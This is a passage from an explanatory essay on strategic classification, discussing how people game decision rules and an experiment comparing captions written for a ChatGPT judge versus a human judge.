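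This need not conflict with Hardt and colleagues' report that their method beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming. By a small amount, they mean that each person can change their features only slightly, not that only a few people do it. They tested the method with simulated gaming on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It still performed well when they gave it wrong assumptions about how hard the features are to change.

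Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice and suggest raising a mark gradually while people learn how the system works. More recent theory, including *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), allows for people who only partly understand the rule or what causes what. Finding out which mistakes people actually make takes experiments.

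### Writing for ChatGPT or for a person

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. Everyone saw the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and could earn a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. The researchers then had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade all the captions. ChatGPT's grading cost $11.67 and the students' cost $6,480, which helps explain why organisations are tempted to automate.

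| | Told ChatGPT would judge | Told a person would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's average grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Students' average grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote more in less time and were about twice as likely to paste in text, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of outside help. Overall, ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades, but the students gave them slightly higher ones. The researchers conclude that quality fell, because both ChatGPT and the students gave these captions lower grades than captions of the same length by the other group. That comparison is open to question, since the choice of judge affected how long the captions were.

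The participants also seem to have misjudged what the judges would reward. They wrote less for a human judge than for ChatGPT, and Almog and colleagues suspect this was because they thought a person would prefer something concise. But an extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the student judges and only half a point from ChatGPT.

The experiment took about 75 minutes per person, so it measured first reactions rather than tricks learned over months, like those of Pearson's candidates. Participants said that a high score from a person would make them happier than one from ChatGPT, by 4.41 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, and Almog and colleagues suggest that this may have led them to take more care. That response has little to do with gaming, and strategic classification models leave out the motive behind it because they assume that people care only about the decision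 and the effort or money it takes to change it.
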